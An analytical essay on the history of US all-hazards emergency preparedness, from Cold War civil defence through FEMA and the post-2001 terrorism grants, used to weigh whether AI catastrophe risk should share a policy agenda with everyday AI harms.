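# All-hazards preparedness as a precedent for grouping AI catastrophe with other AI harms

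## What all-hazards preparedness is and where it came from, 1950–2001

Under all-hazards preparedness, a government uses the same plans, organisations and capabilities to prepare for floods, earthquakes, epidemics, chemical spills and armed attack, and adds to them only where a particular threat requires it. In the United States the approach grew out of civil defence, the Cold War effort to protect civilians from nuclear attack. In 1993 it became the organising idea of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which coordinates the federal response to disasters.

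The all-hazards approach does not settle how to divide money among the threats it covers. In 2002, when Congress was considering whether to move FEMA into a new Department of Homeland Security, a research report for its members, *Proposed Transfer of FEMA to the Department of Homeland Security*, described the division of resources between natural disasters and homeland security as an issue already decades old.

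People who work on AI risk look to this history because they face a similar choice about whether to group a rare catastrophe with more common harms. Some worry most about AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or a lasting loss of human control through AI systems or their misuse, while others work on everyday harms such as fraud, discrimination, unsafe chatbots and job loss. A common agenda might win more supporters and secure staff and powers that serve both groups. But everyday harms might crowd out work on catastrophe, or fear of catastrophe might crowd out work on everyday harms. AI policy is too new to show which outcome is more likely, but emergency management has about seventy years of budgets, reorganisations and failures to examine.

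### Why plan for every disaster at once

Disasters with different causes create much the same work for responders. In *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing*, the sociologist E. L. Quarantelli (1994) drew on about four decades of research to distinguish two kinds of demand. Agent-generated demands come from the hazard itself (the "agent"). For example, a flood creates a need for sandbags, and a radiation leak creates a need for medical examinations. Response-generated demands come from the effort to help. Organisations that have never worked together converge on one place and have to move people and equipment, divide tasks, share information and coordinate with each other. Researchers counted 346 organisations at a massive fire near Nanticoke, Canada, in 1990.

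The demands created by the hazard itself vary so much that an agency can plan for them only up to a point. The demands of the response recur in every disaster, so planning for them is always useful. Even work with the public varies less than one might expect. The same kind of warning gets people to leave home whether the danger is a cyclone, a chemical spill or fallout. In Quarantelli's view, the plan depends on how fast the event arrives, how much warning it gives and how far it reaches. An earthquake and an explosion are alike in that neither usually allows evacuation beforehand, while two chemical accidents may have little in common.

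Quarantelli concluded from this that one organisation should coordinate planning for all kinds of disaster, with special provisions for tasks such as decontaminating a radiated area. He expected this arrangement to lower costs and leave fewer gaps and overlaps. He also thought it was better politically, because the groups that care about different hazards would together form "a more powerful constituency". Research on how people behave in evacuations cannot show whether that political prediction is correct.

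Quarantelli's argument applies across hazards with different causes, but much less across events of different sizes. It gives good reason to plan for a flood and a chemical spill together, but rather less reason to treat a catastrophe as a larger version of a familiar problem. Many officials in the US chemical industry told his colleagues that planning for a toxic release only required extending everyday safety measures. Quarantelli called such views "simply wrong". A fire crew that rushes to an unidentified chemical as it would to a burning house can turn a minor accident into a major one. He added that catastrophes differ from disasters as much as disasters differ from everyday emergencies, and that they need somewhat different planning.

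An all-hazards agency saves more when more of its work is shared capacity, meaning staff, equipment, plans or powers that are useful against several threats. An anthrax vaccine is threat-specific capacity because it does nothing against a hurricane. Federal auditors tried to count the overlap in 2005. Donahue, Cunnion and colleagues (2012), in *The All Needs Approach to Emergency Response*, found shortcomings in both all-hazards planning and the alternative, planning for one scenario at a time.

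### Civil defence goes to work on floods

The first American version of all-hazards preparedness came largely from local improvisation. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in August 1949, and President Harry Truman signed the Federal Civil Defense Act of 1950 soon afterwards. The law created a federal agency to prepare the country for attack, but it barred federal money for state and local equipment or staff. States and cities therefore had to pay for most of the programme themselves, and they wanted one they could use.

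Roberts (2014), in *The Lessons of Civil Defense Federalism for the Homeland Security Era*, traced how civil defence programmes came to cover natural disasters. In 1953 the federal government moved its natural-disaster programmes into the civil defence agency, and most states made the same change. By 1955, thirty-nine states and the District of Columbia allowed their civil defence programmes to deal with natural disasters and other hazards. The federal government also had a reason to accept this, because it was hard to persuade states and cities to support a programme against overseas attack unless it had some day-to-day use. The Nixon administration later made the practice official under the name "dual use", which in preparedness grants means buying something for one threat that also serves against others.

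By the 1960s the public was judging civil defence by how it handled storms. Portland, Oregon, abolished its programme in 1963 because warnings and communications had failed during a windstorm that killed forty people in October 1962. When Hurricane Betsy flooded New Orleans in 1965, civil defence officials ran shelters for tens of thousands of people. The nuclear weapons scientist Edward Teller and the city's mayor both assumed that civil defence was responsible for dealing with hurricanes. Teller complained that a more alert organisation would have evacuated the city faster, and the mayor replied that New Orleans had the best civil defence there was.

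Roberts considers this a success and an argument for giving local governments discretion. His evidence is mostly about how widely states adopted the programmes and how long the organisations lasted, with less on how many lives they saved. Still, local offices created out of fear of nuclear attack spent much of their effort on floods and fires, which suggests that preparing for a feared threat does not always take resources from ordinary ones. The programme did poorly at protecting people from nuclear attack. In March 1960, North Carolina reported shelters in only twenty-five private homes and two public buildings.

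### FEMA's nuclear decade

By the late 1970s many federal agencies handled disasters, sometimes working against each other, and state and local leaders pressed for a single agency. President Jimmy Carter created FEMA in 1979 out of more than 100 programmes. According to a Hoover Institution history of the agency, he hoped it would allow "more rational decisions on the relative costs and benefits" of different approaches to disasters, which is the all-hazards ideal applied to budgets. But one participant compared the result to making a cake with the milk still in the bottle and the flour still in the sack, because Carter had avoided a fight with Congress by moving the old programmes over with their staff, political appointees and procedures intact.

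Under President Ronald Reagan, the nuclear mission came first. Civil defence, the publicly visible part of that mission, grew and then shrank. Time's *Dig a Hole* reported a request of $252 million for civil defence, 90 per cent more than in fiscal 1982, much of it for plans to evacuate likely target cities. By the mid-1980s, the White House budget office wanted to cut the programme from $181 million to $119 million. The Heritage Foundation's *Is Ronald Reagan Abandoning Civil Defense?* attacked the proposal.

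Lipman and Jaspin (1993) revealed in *Disaster Agency Focused Mainly on Nuclear War* that FEMA had also secretly spent $1.3 billion over ten years preparing to keep the government running during a nuclear war. The money paid for 300 vehicles in five mobile units, with generators, satellite dishes and a tanker that could draw fuel from surviving petrol stations. Only 20 members of Congress had the clearance to know about the programme. Nearly a third of FEMA's employees worked on it, three times as many as worked on natural disasters.

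The two reporters also calculated that FEMA spent almost $12 on this programme for every dollar it spent responding to natural disasters. At twelve to one, disaster response comes to about $110 million over the whole decade, far too little to include relief payments to stricken communities, so the ratio probably compares the cost of preparing for war with the cost of FEMA's own response work. Even on that narrower measure the imbalance is large, and the staffing figures also show one. The sociologist Charles Perrow (2005) concluded in *Using Organizations* that under Reagan the agency's main goal, disaster relief, was "starved of resources" while its security work flourished.

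### Hurricane Andrew and the turn to natural disasters

Hurricane Andrew struck south Florida on August 24, 1992. According to a Columbia University case study, it caused a record $30 billion in damage and left roughly 160,000 people homeless. The town of Homestead had one working telephone, and its city manager begged FEMA for 100 hand-held radios. Lipman and Jaspin reported that FEMA sent vans that could transmit encrypted messages to military aircraft halfway around the world. The vans ended up supplying electricity and 36 telephone lines to officials in Miami. FEMA's own hurricane team had to buy walkie-talkies from Radio Shack, and most of the employees working on Andrew did not know what equipment their agency owned.

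Spending on the wrong threat does not fully explain what went wrong. *Coping with Catastrophe* (1993), the report of the National Academy of Public Administration panel that Congress asked to investigate, likened FEMA to "a patient in triage" and blamed neglect by Congress and the White House, a patchwork of laws and the uneven quality of political appointees. Relations between Dade County, its cities and the state were poor before the storm and no better after it. Secrecy also did damage. Generators and satellite equipment are useful in a hurricane, so much of the $1.3 billion could have bought shared capacity, but classification restricted it to one threat. Giving the disaster staff access to the fleet would have helped Florida without any shift of money between budgets.

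The panel urged the government to shift its emphasis from national security to domestic emergencies, "using an all-hazards approach". James Lee Witt, who had run emergency management in Arkansas, made this shift after becoming FEMA's director in 1993. He gave priority to programmes that could be used in many kinds of disaster, and therefore all year round. He closed the national security division, reassigned more than 100 defence and security staff and removed the security clearances of nearly 40 per cent of the employees who held them. During the Midwest floods in the summer of 1993, FEMA sent out communications vehicles it had previously reserved for national security. Witt also funded mitigation, which means reducing damage before a disaster happens, for example by raising houses above the flood line. By January 2001 some 250 communities had joined his main mitigation programme, according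 to the Illinois Times.

FEMA's reputation recovered, but a long-serving employee quoted in the Hoover Institution history said of Witt, "I say he reduced the importance of some hazards at the expense of others." Witt at first declined to take on more terrorism work because he thought the threat too unpredictable for the agency to handle well. A national commission that looked for a lead agency on domestic security between 1998 and 2001 also found FEMA unsuited to the job. Risk alone did not determine who received relief money. President Bill Clinton refused aid to Chicago, in safely Democratic Illinois, after a flood did $6.7 million of damage in 1994, but a year later he granted it to New Orleans, in politically competitive Louisiana, after a $10 million flood. Under the all-hazards label, priorities shifted from attack to weather in the 1990s, then towards counter-terrorism grants after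 2001.

### Dilution, capture and the charge of misallocation

Two terms describe such shifts. Dilution occurs when a threat gets less money or attention than its risk warrants because it shares an agenda with other threats. Capture occurs when one threat gets more of the shared agenda's money or attention than its risk warrants. Both can happen at once, since the excess that goes to one threat may come at the expense of the others.

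Both are easy to confuse with ordinary budget changes. For example, a hypothetical agency that prepares for three threats might see its budget grow from $100 million to $250 million after an attack.

| Threat | Before | Share before | After | Share after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Storms and floods | $60m | 60% | $75m | 30% |
| Armed attack | $30m | 30% | $165m | 66% |
| Epidemics | $10m | 10% | $10m | 4% |

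A flood manager can complain that the share for floods has halved, a budget official can reply that flood funding is up by a quarter, and someone else can point out that 90 per cent of the new money went to armed attack. All three would be correct, but these figures don't establish dilution or capture because they don't account for risk. If armed attack really made up two-thirds of the danger that the agency could reduce, spending 66 per cent of the budget on it would be about right.

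A critic needs a measure of risk to call a division of money a mistake. Suppose, purely for illustration, that in the 1980s the yearly chance of a nuclear war that would kill 50 million Americans was one in a thousand. The expected toll was then 50,000 deaths a year, while Hurricane Andrew killed 23 people. By that measure, even a twelve-to-one split in favor of preparing for nuclear war could have given it too little money.

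But a large risk justifies spending only if the spending reduces it, so the critic also needs to measure what the money achieves. By that measure, FEMA's secret programme looks much weaker. A fleet of trucks might have kept some officials in contact after an attack, but it would have protected very few of the 50 million. Perhaps visible preparations helped persuade Moscow that Washington was serious, as the Hoover Institution history allows, though a programme hidden from nearly all of Congress seems poorly suited to that. The case for calling FEMA's 1980s budget a capture rests much more on this poor return than on the ratio.

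The criticism that nuclear planning displaced disaster work also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Money taken from nuclear planning would not necessarily have gone to hurricanes. The National Academy of Public Administration panel observed that emergency management has almost no natural constituency until a disaster strikes, and without the Soviet threat Congress might have spent less on preparedness of every kind. In the 1950s, the threat of nuclear attack gave states a reason to set up the offices that later handled their floods. The criticism is more plausible for the 1980s, when FEMA already existed and had a duty to respond to hurricanes. Even then, no one can tell from the budget how much of the $1.3 billion Florida would otherwise have received.

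## How terrorism took most new preparedness money, 2001–2005

FEMA began to turn back towards preparing for attacks a few months before September 11, 2001. That May, President George W. Bush told the agency to create an Office of National Preparedness to coordinate federal plans for dealing with the effects of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. After the September 11 attacks, Congress greatly increased its grants for preparing state and local emergency crews. Officials still called the policy all-hazards, but at least 70 per cent of the growth in the main grants between 2001 and 2005 went to programmes restricted to terrorism.

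### Congress divides preparedness by cause

At first, Bush wanted FEMA to control the money. His budget for fiscal 2003, which began in October 2002, asked for $3.5 billion to help first responders such as police, fire and medical crews. FEMA's new office would have run the programme and absorbed the Office for Domestic Preparedness, which the Justice Department had set up in 1998 to train and equip local crews for attacks with weapons of mass destruction.

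Congress did the reverse, keeping the Justice Department's office and giving it the terrorism work of FEMA's office (Bea 2002, *Transfer of FEMA to the Department of Homeland Security*). Supporters argued that the Justice office already worked with police and other responders. Critics replied that FEMA had run grants for firefighters and emergency managers for years, and that splitting the work defeated the purpose of a merger. James Lee Witt, who had turned FEMA towards natural disasters in the 1990s, proposed a different split: moving FEMA's national security programmes to the new department and leaving the rest of the agency independent. Some members of Congress also worried that search and rescue and disaster relief would suffer inside a security department.

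President Bush signed the Homeland Security Act on November 25, 2002. Section 101 lists terrorism first in the Department of Homeland Security's primary mission: preventing attacks, reducing the country's vulnerability to them, and limiting the damage from any that occur. Later items require the department to carry out all the functions of the agencies it absorbed, and not to let those without a direct link to homeland security be "diminished or neglected" unless Congress specifically agrees. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security* (2002), the department also became responsible for helping state and local governments prepare for all disasters.

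Within the department, however, the Office for Domestic Preparedness had primary responsibility for terrorism and FEMA for other disasters. Congress told them to cooperate closely. The Act kept the all-hazards language but divided the planning by cause, whereas Quarantelli had recommended a single organisation.

FEMA moved into the Department of Homeland Security on March 1, 2003, as part of a directorate for emergency preparedness and response. The terrorism grant office went to the directorate for borders and transport. *Federal Emergency Management and Homeland Security Organization* (Hogue and Bea, 2006) pointed out that Congress had not defined FEMA as a distinct unit within the department and had given the secretary wide freedom to rearrange the agency. Tom Ridge, the first secretary, used that freedom in early 2004 to merge the terrorism grant office into a new office that reported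 directly to him and managed grants from across the department. He wanted a single point of contact for states and cities, which had long complained about applying to several agencies. But an office that began with a focus on weapons of mass destruction now also ran the main grants for firefighters and local emergency managers, both of which had come from FEMA.

### "Especially terrorism"

Bush set out how the system should work in two presidential directives, which are written orders to federal agencies. In directive 5, issued in February 2003, he ordered a single national response plan for every kind of emergency and a single command system, so that crews from different places and services could work under the same procedures. From fiscal 2005, states had to adopt the command system to qualify for federal preparedness money. The department based it partly on a system that responders had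 first used against California wildfires in the 1960s and that many fire and police departments already used for all sorts of emergencies. The command system was the kind of shared capacity that all-hazards planners recommend.

In Directive 8, issued in December 2003, Bush ordered the department to write a national all-hazards preparedness goal, with targets that balanced the threat and size of terrorist attacks and other disasters against the resources needed to deal with them. He told agencies to allocate preparedness grants according to population, critical infrastructure and other risk factors, "particularly terrorism threats". The grants were to build capacity for major events, "especially terrorism", and were not mainly for the everyday work of local crews.

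Directive 8 allowed officials to spend most of the money on terrorism. Congress gave them less discretion by restricting three of the four largest grant programmes to preparing for or preventing terrorist attacks. The department also planned mainly for attacks, which made up 12 of the 15 emergencies it used to work out what responders needed.

### Where the grants went

Shortly before Hurricane Katrina, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Homeland Security* (2005) that the department's agencies had awarded $11.3 billion to state and local governments in four years, mainly to prepare for terrorism. The table shows GAO's figures for fiscal 2005, with each programme's share of the total.

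| Programme | Purpose | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| State Homeland Security Grants | Terrorism | about $1,100m | 33% |
| Urban Area Security Initiative | Terrorism | $885m | 26% |
| Law Enforcement Terrorism Prevention | Terrorism | $400m | 12% |
| Assistance to Firefighters | All hazards | $715m | 21% |
| Emergency Management Performance Grants | All hazards | $180m | 5% |
| Smaller programmes | All hazards | $65m | 2% |

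The three terrorism programmes received almost $2.4 billion, or 71 per cent, and the all-hazards programmes received about $960 million, or 29 per cent. About three-quarters of the all-hazards money went to fire departments rather than general disaster planning. Grants supporting state and local emergency management offices, which plan for floods and hurricanes as well as attacks, made up only 5 per cent of the total. These figures exclude federal disaster relief, which FEMA paid for separately and which could reach billions of dollars in a bad year.

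Terrorism grants also grew much faster. The state grants rose from about $109 million in fiscal 2001 to almost $1.1 billion in fiscal 2005. The urban grants reached $885 million, while the programme they grew out of had received $21 million in 2001. GAO found that all-hazards grants also increased substantially, but more slowly.

Congress did not fund the police programme until fiscal 2004, so the three terrorism programmes together grew by about $2.25 billion. The all-hazards programmes already had some money in 2001, so they grew by less than their entire 2005 budget of $960 million. Terrorism therefore took more than 70 per cent of the increase.

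The state grants peaked in 2003, which a comparison of only 2001 and 2005 misses. *Homeland Security* (Jenkins, 2005), which GAO director William Jenkins presented to Congress in April 2005, reports that they rose from $316 million in fiscal 2002 to $2.07 billion in 2003, then fell to $1.68 billion in 2004 and $1.06 billion in 2005. The new police programme replaced part of the money lost in 2004, but it also shrank the following year.

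The fall in firefighter grants in fiscal 2005 is weaker evidence than it first seems that terrorism took money from other hazards, because Congress cut terrorism grants by more. Firefighter grants fell 5 per cent, from $750 million in fiscal 2004 to $715 million. Terrorism programmes fell 11 per cent, from about $3.05 billion to $2.7 billion, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *FY2005 Appropriations for First Responder Preparedness* (2006), counting security grants for ports and transport in both years. Grants for emergency management offices stayed at $180 million.

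The administration's requests favoured terrorism preparedness more strongly than Congress did. For fiscal 2005 it asked for $500 million for firefighters, and Congress provided $715 million. For fiscal 2006 it asked for $500 million again. Up to 2005, all-hazards programmes had mostly gained money while losing share, but the 2006 request would have cut all-hazards grants by a quarter, to about $720 million, with nearly all of the cut falling on fire departments. Terrorism grants would have risen from almost $2.4 billion to about $2.6 billion, though the new figure included about $600 million for protecting ports, transit systems and other infrastructure.

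### The case for putting terrorism first

Many senior officials expected another attack. The Director of Central Intelligence had testified that it might be only a matter of time before terrorists tried to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in the United States. Bea wrote in 2002 that future attacks might kill millions of people, destabilise the economy or destroy parts of the government, whereas even a devastating hurricane or earthquake does most of its damage in one region. If such an attack was at all likely, the expected harm could justify a large share of the budget, as with the hypothetical nuclear war in the previous section.

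There was also a good argument for catching up on terrorism preparedness. States had dealt with storms and floods for decades, and the department's officials said they worried less about natural disasters because they had so much experience and data to work from. There was little of either for terrorism. The national commission that investigated the September 11 attacks reported that before 2001 no federal department had made defending the country against domestic attack its first priority. A programme that starts from $21 million can grow forty-fold without becoming too large, and an extra dollar may well do more good where a government has spent little. Twelve of the responder departments GAO visited named radiological and biological attacks among the events for which they were least prepared.

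These are reasons to spend much more on terrorism than in 2001, but they do not show that 71 per cent was the right share. Showing that would have required comparing risks and returns across disasters, which the department had not done. GAO found that the department was running the grants "without a solid risk-based decision framework" and did not expect to have one fully in place before October 2008. Officials said the likelihood of terrorism was too uncertain to plan around, so they had planned around consequences instead. That approach favours whichever threat has the worst imaginable outcome. The charge of capture is therefore plausible but unproven.

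### A minimum for every state

The way the department divided the state grants is harder to defend, because it fitted the risk of terrorism badly too. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 guaranteed every state at least 0.75 per cent of the money. The minimums for the 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico came to 39 per cent, and four smaller territories with 0.25 per cent each brought the total to 40 per cent. The department divided the other 60 per cent by population, so no part of the formula measured the threat of attack.

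In fiscal 2005 the minimum was about $8 million per state. Wyoming, with about half a million people, received $9 million in all. That was $18.00 per resident, compared with $2.57 in New York State, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fiscal Year 2005 Homeland Security Grant Program*.

The urban grants narrowed the gap because the department awarded them partly according to threat and critical infrastructure. New York City received $214 million, a quarter of the programme. Across the six grants the department had combined by then, not counting those for firefighters, Wyoming still received $27.80 per resident and New York State $15.54. Florida, which several hurricanes had hit in 2004, received $6.07. Neither formula directly accounted for storms, floods or earthquakes.

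The September 11 commission recommended in 2004 that the government distribute preparedness money strictly by risk and vulnerability, and warned against a programme for "general revenue sharing". Opponents doubted that the Department of Homeland Security could measure risk well enough. They pointed out that it had raised the national threat level in August 2004 based partly on intelligence that reportedly dated from before September 11. Some also argued that protecting the likeliest targets might only send terrorists to easier ones.

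The House and Senate both passed bills that would have made the formula account for risk while keeping some minimum for every state, but the final law left the change out. According to Jenkins's testimony to Congress, a later proposal from the House Homeland Security Committee would have cut the equally shared portion from 40 per cent to about 14 per cent. A guaranteed minimum gives every senator a reason to support a programme, and it may have helped to keep total funding high. If so, the terrorism grants won the kind of broad political support that Quarantelli hoped all-hazards planning would attract, but did so by sending money to places where an attack was unlikely.

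### The argument over dual use

States that worried more about storms than attacks could still try to spend terrorism money on purchases that served both purposes. They had already fought the federal government over similar restrictions on civil defence funds. In 1981 Congress allowed states to use those funds for natural disasters as long as this did not weaken preparations for attack, but the Reagan administration then made the grants conditional on planning for nuclear war. Washington and Oregon gave up federal money rather than comply, and the dispute lasted until Congress added the all-hazards approach to civil defence law in 1993.

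A milder version of the dispute returned after 2001. Between May 2004 and May 2005, GAO interviewed officials from 69 fire, police, medical and other responder departments in ten states. Of the 39 departments that answered a question about federal training, exercises and grants, 31 disagreed that these focused on all hazards. Thirty-seven of the 69 wanted more flexibility to prepare for the events most likely in their area. Officials in ten departments said they were much more likely to face a hurricane, flood or wildfire than an attack with weapons of mass destruction.

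GAO chose the places for their variety and warned that the answers could not be generalized to responders elsewhere. The 31 critics made up 79 per cent of the departments that answered the question but only 45 per cent of those visited. Grant recipients also usually prefer fewer conditions, whatever the balance of risks. The critics' complaint shows that federal and local priorities differed, but fire chiefs' views about which emergencies are most likely are not enough to decide how much the country should spend on unlikely ones.

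The department replied that its rules had always allowed dual use and that states should have asked if they were unsure. Its officials called such flexibility "reasonable, acceptable, and expected", although they had not drawn up the list of approved equipment with other disasters in mind. They said they had promoted dual use more actively for fiscal 2005. Nextgov's *First responders criticize fed priorities*, published in September 2005, described this as a change the department had made only that year, after complaints. Both accounts could be true, because local officials who thought the rules forbade a purchase, or who feared an audit, would have benefited little from flexibility they had not been told about.

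Much of the $2.4 billion in terrorism funding also helped responders prepare for other disasters, such as floods and fires. State and local officials told GAO that they had found uses in other emergencies for most of the equipment and training they received. They preferred to buy things with more than one use, partly to stop equipment from "rotting on the shelf" and partly because crews stay skilled with tools they use every day. GAO also judged that 30 of the 36 capabilities the department wanted responders to have would be useful in any kind of disaster.

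But dual use helped more with equipment than with staffing. States planned to spend 78 per cent of their fiscal 2004 state grants on equipment, and the department did not let them use the money to hire staff. Ridge told the Senate that paying state and local employees was not a federal responsibility. A county could use radios bought with a terrorism grant in a flood, but it could not use the grant to hire someone to write its flood plan. Only the emergency management grants could pay emergency managers' salaries, and most states had to match those grants with their own money. Forty-eight of the 69 departments told GAO that they had trouble finding money for staff, maintenance and other continuing costs.

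In the summer of 2005, it was still unclear how much safer the $11.3 billion had made anyone from terrorists or storms. GAO could not say what the grants had achieved because the department had no basic, comparable standards for how well responders should perform.

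## How much preparation different disasters share: the 2005 audit

GAO's 2005 audit also has the best available estimate of how much preparation different disasters share. GAO judged 30 of the 36 capabilities on the department's list useful beyond terrorism, and most of those 30 concerned work after a disaster. Five of the other six involved stopping an attack before it happened. This supports the all-hazards approach for work after a disaster, but GAO was counting headings on an official list, so what we can conclude from the count depends on how the department drew up that list.

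### From 15 scenarios to 36 capabilities

The list began with 15 emergency scenarios that the president's Homeland Security Council developed for planning. Twelve were terrorist attacks, from a nuclear explosion to food contamination. The other three were an earthquake, a hurricane and an influenza pandemic. The council left out floods, the country's most frequent natural disaster, along with industrial and transport accidents. According to the department, the council omitted emergencies that responders already handled well, or that needed nothing beyond what the 15 scenarios required.

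The council did not rank the scenarios by risk. *National Planning Scenarios* (2006) describes the aim as finding the fewest credible cases that would cover the range of tasks responders might face. That aim doesn't require a ranking, because a rare event can reveal a missing skill as well as a common event can. But some state and local officials told GAO they doubted that the scenarios were plausible and that so many of them should be attacks.

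The Department of Homeland Security gave two reasons for emphasizing attacks. Its draft preparedness goal said that catastrophic attacks were the gravest threat and the one for which the country was least prepared, according to Bea's *The National Preparedness System* (2005). Its *Target Capabilities List* (2007) said that the extra terrorism scenarios made up for a lack of experience with such events.

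The second reason is stronger, because many of the attack scenarios were not especially deadly. Bea's summary gives projected deaths of 87,000 in the pandemic, 17,500 in an attack on a chlorine tank, 1,400 in the earthquake and 1,000 in the hurricane. At least seven of the 12 attacks would kill fewer people than the hurricane, and two of them would kill no one. The summary also puts the economic damage from a Category 5 hurricane striking a major city in the "millions of dollars", although Hurricane Andrew had cost about $30 billion. The low figure may be a mistake, but it gives no sign that anyone had studied the hurricane scenario carefully.

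The department then listed the tasks that each scenario would require and merged the duplicates, which left more than 1,600. It worked with state and local responders to pick out about 300 critical tasks, mainly those needed to save lives, prevent serious injuries or limit major damage to property. It grouped these into 36 capabilities, each a combination of plans, people, equipment, training and exercises that allows responders to carry out a set of related tasks. The department did not expect any town to have all 36, because towns could call on their neighbours or the federal government.

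In the pandemic scenario, for example, the critical tasks included coordinating medical services, immunising people and managing public information. One of the 36 capabilities was mass prophylaxis, which aimed to get preventive drugs or vaccines to everyone affected in time to prevent deaths and injuries. Health departments would need the same capability after an anthrax attack and could use many of the same staff, clinics and delivery plans, but they would need different drugs. A single heading can therefore cover both shared and threat-specific capacity.

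### What GAO found

GAO read the department's detailed description of each capability and classified the capability as either specific to terrorism or applicable to all hazards. Department officials reviewed the results and agreed with them.

| Mission | Specific to terrorism | Applicable to all hazards |
|---|---:|---:|
| Common to all missions | 0 | 2 |
| Prevention | 5 | 0 |
| Protection | 1 | 4 |
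| Response | 0 | 21 |
| Recovery | 0 | 3 |
| **Total** | **6** | **30** |

The five prevention capabilities were detecting dangerous materials such as chemical or nuclear weapons, investigating terrorists, collecting intelligence, sharing it, and analysing it. The one protection capability specific to terrorism was guarding critical infrastructure against attack. The two common capabilities were planning and communications.

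The overlap in response and recovery fits Quarantelli's argument that different disasters create much the same work. A chemical attack resembles a spill from a lorry or rail car, and engineers have to inspect damaged buildings after both an earthquake and a bombing. One expert told GAO that the response at the Pentagon on September 11 combined the familiar jobs of handling a plane crash, a building fire, a collapsed structure, a crime scene and a crowd.

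Public anxiety creates similar work for hospitals in different disasters. Hospitals need what planners call medical surge, the ability to treat many more patients than usual. After the attack on the World Trade Center, about 15 times as many uninjured people sought medical treatment as people who had inhaled smoke. A public health official told GAO to expect something similar in an outbreak of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), when healthy people might mistake ordinary symptoms for the disease. In both cases, hospitals would need extra staff to examine worried people.

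GAO also asked the responder departments it visited how much terrorism differed from natural and accidental disasters. Of the 54 that answered about response, 37 (69 per cent) said terrorism was very similar or more similar than different. For recovery, 31 of 51 (61 per cent) gave one of those answers. For prevention, 29 of 52 (56 per cent) said terrorism was very different or more different than similar.

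These answers fit GAO's pattern, though less neatly than the table suggests. GAO classed every response capability as shared, yet 17 of the 54 departments did not call response similar. Those 17 may have been considering the danger or scale of the job, whereas GAO asked only whether a capability had uses outside terrorism. GAO did not choose the departments to be representative, so the percentages are only a rough check on its classification.

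The department itself estimated that responders would have to perform about 80 per cent of the necessary tasks in any of the 15 scenarios. Taken literally, this looks too high, because responders to a cyberattack on banks that injured no one would have little need for search and rescue, triage or a temporary mortuary. The estimate also came from the same scenarios as the 36 capabilities, so it is not independent evidence for GAO's result.

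### What "30 of 36" does not measure

The 30 capabilities that GAO counted as "applicable to all hazards" are shared in that they have uses beyond terrorism, but some serve only a few kinds of emergency. Quarantine has little use after an earthquake, and GAO included bomb disposal because police bomb squads already did it as part of their regular work.

The count also doesn't show how much of the preparation for natural disasters a terrorism programme would provide. The Department of Homeland Security started mainly from attacks and asked what responders would need. GAO then asked which of those needs also arose in other disasters. It had no category for capabilities useful only in natural disasters, and the list was unlikely to contain many. The department assumed that local governments could already handle most routine emergencies, and its 2007 list did not cover seasonal flooding or require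 strong levees. The first version, which Bea described, had a separate heading for water rescue, but by 2007 the only search and rescue heading was marked "Land-Based".

GAO did not assess whether the department had chosen the right scenarios, tasks or capabilities, so its result depends on a list that others wrote. Twenty-one of the 36 headings covered response, where GAO found complete overlap, and only five covered prevention, where it found none. With more prevention headings, the overall share of overlap would have been lower, even with no change in what responders could do.

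Small changes in how capabilities are grouped also affect the total. By 2007 the department had split disease investigation and laboratory testing into two capabilities, and had moved intelligence sharing from prevention to the group common to all missions. With these changes and GAO's classification otherwise the same, 32 of 37 capabilities would count as shared, or 86 per cent instead of 83.

A count of headings doesn't measure spending either, because it gives managing volunteers the same weight as detecting a nuclear weapon. If each of the six terrorism capabilities cost five times as much as each of the 30 shared ones, the six would take half of the total budget, even though the shared ones would still make up 83 per cent of the list. GAO did not estimate what the capabilities cost or how many lives each might save, so its figure does not measure how much of the spending on terrorism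 also helped with other disasters.

### The same capability at a different scale

Capabilities with the same name can require very different amounts of work. The 2007 list includes planning assumptions for triage and ambulance services in several emergencies. In its anthrax scenario, 330,000 people are exposed and 13,000 become infected. A quarter of those infected, about 3,250 people, need an ambulance, most of them in the first week. For a contagious disease such as plague or avian influenza, the department assumed that 20 to 30 per cent of the population would be affected and that half of the sick would need transport. A city of one million would then have 100,000 to 150,000 patients to transport over days to months, at least 30 times as many as in the anthrax scenario.

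An ambulance service that is ready for such an epidemic may be far from ready for a chemical attack. The attack would produce fewer patients, but most of them would need transport within hours. Crews would have to wear protective equipment, and patients would need decontamination before treatment. The department also warned that neighbouring areas might refuse contaminated or infectious patients, so a mutual aid agreement that works well after a tornado could fail in a chemical attack or an epidemic.

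GAO acknowledged part of this problem, noting that a terrorist attack might require responders to use more capabilities at once, or to bring in more people and a wider range of equipment. Bea went further, warning that agencies thinking only in all-hazards terms might miss demands specific to attacks, such as decontamination or protecting rescuers from a second bomb aimed at them.

A nuclear explosion is the extreme case. *National Planning Scenarios* predicts that many rescuers, with the training and equipment they had at the time, would expose themselves to very large and possibly fatal doses of radiation. The most effective way to save lives might be to tell people in the path of the fallout whether to shelter or leave, rather than to rescue people injured by the blast. Evacuation and public warning are shared capabilities, but a crew that followed its usual habits could make matters worse,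 as Quarantelli had warned about chemical spills.

### Why overlap is low before an event and high after it

These problems make "30 of 36" a poor estimate of how much preparation disasters share overall, but they cast less doubt on the finding that disasters share more of their response than their prevention. Responders deal with injuries, fires and broken buildings, which can look alike whatever caused them. Preventing an event means acting on its cause, and the causes have little in common, so the intelligence work that uncovers a terrorist cell does not help with earthquakes.

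Prevention showed no overlap partly because the department defined it as deterring, detecting and stopping terrorists before they struck, which made everything under that heading specific to terrorism. A broader definition would probably not have raised the overlap much. It might have added safety inspections at chemical plants and measures to keep animal diseases from spreading to people, but each of these, like intelligence work against terrorists, would do little to prevent other kinds of disaster.

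Some work done before an event helps with several threats, especially work that limits damage. GAO classed four of the five protection capabilities as shared across threats, including risk analysis and the investigation of disease outbreaks. Epidemiologists can use the same methods to trace natural and deliberate outbreaks. The exception was the protection of critical infrastructure, but even that included measures with wider uses. Shatterproof glass reduces injuries from storms and bombs, and safer rail cars protect passengers in attacks and accidental collisions.

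Grants for police to prevent terrorist attacks made up about an eighth of the main preparedness grants in fiscal 2005. They were less likely to help with other disasters than money for response.

High overlap in response also matters less when responders could do little about a threat once it had begun, as with some forms of AI catastrophe. Most of the useful work would then have to come earlier, where GAO found the least overlap.

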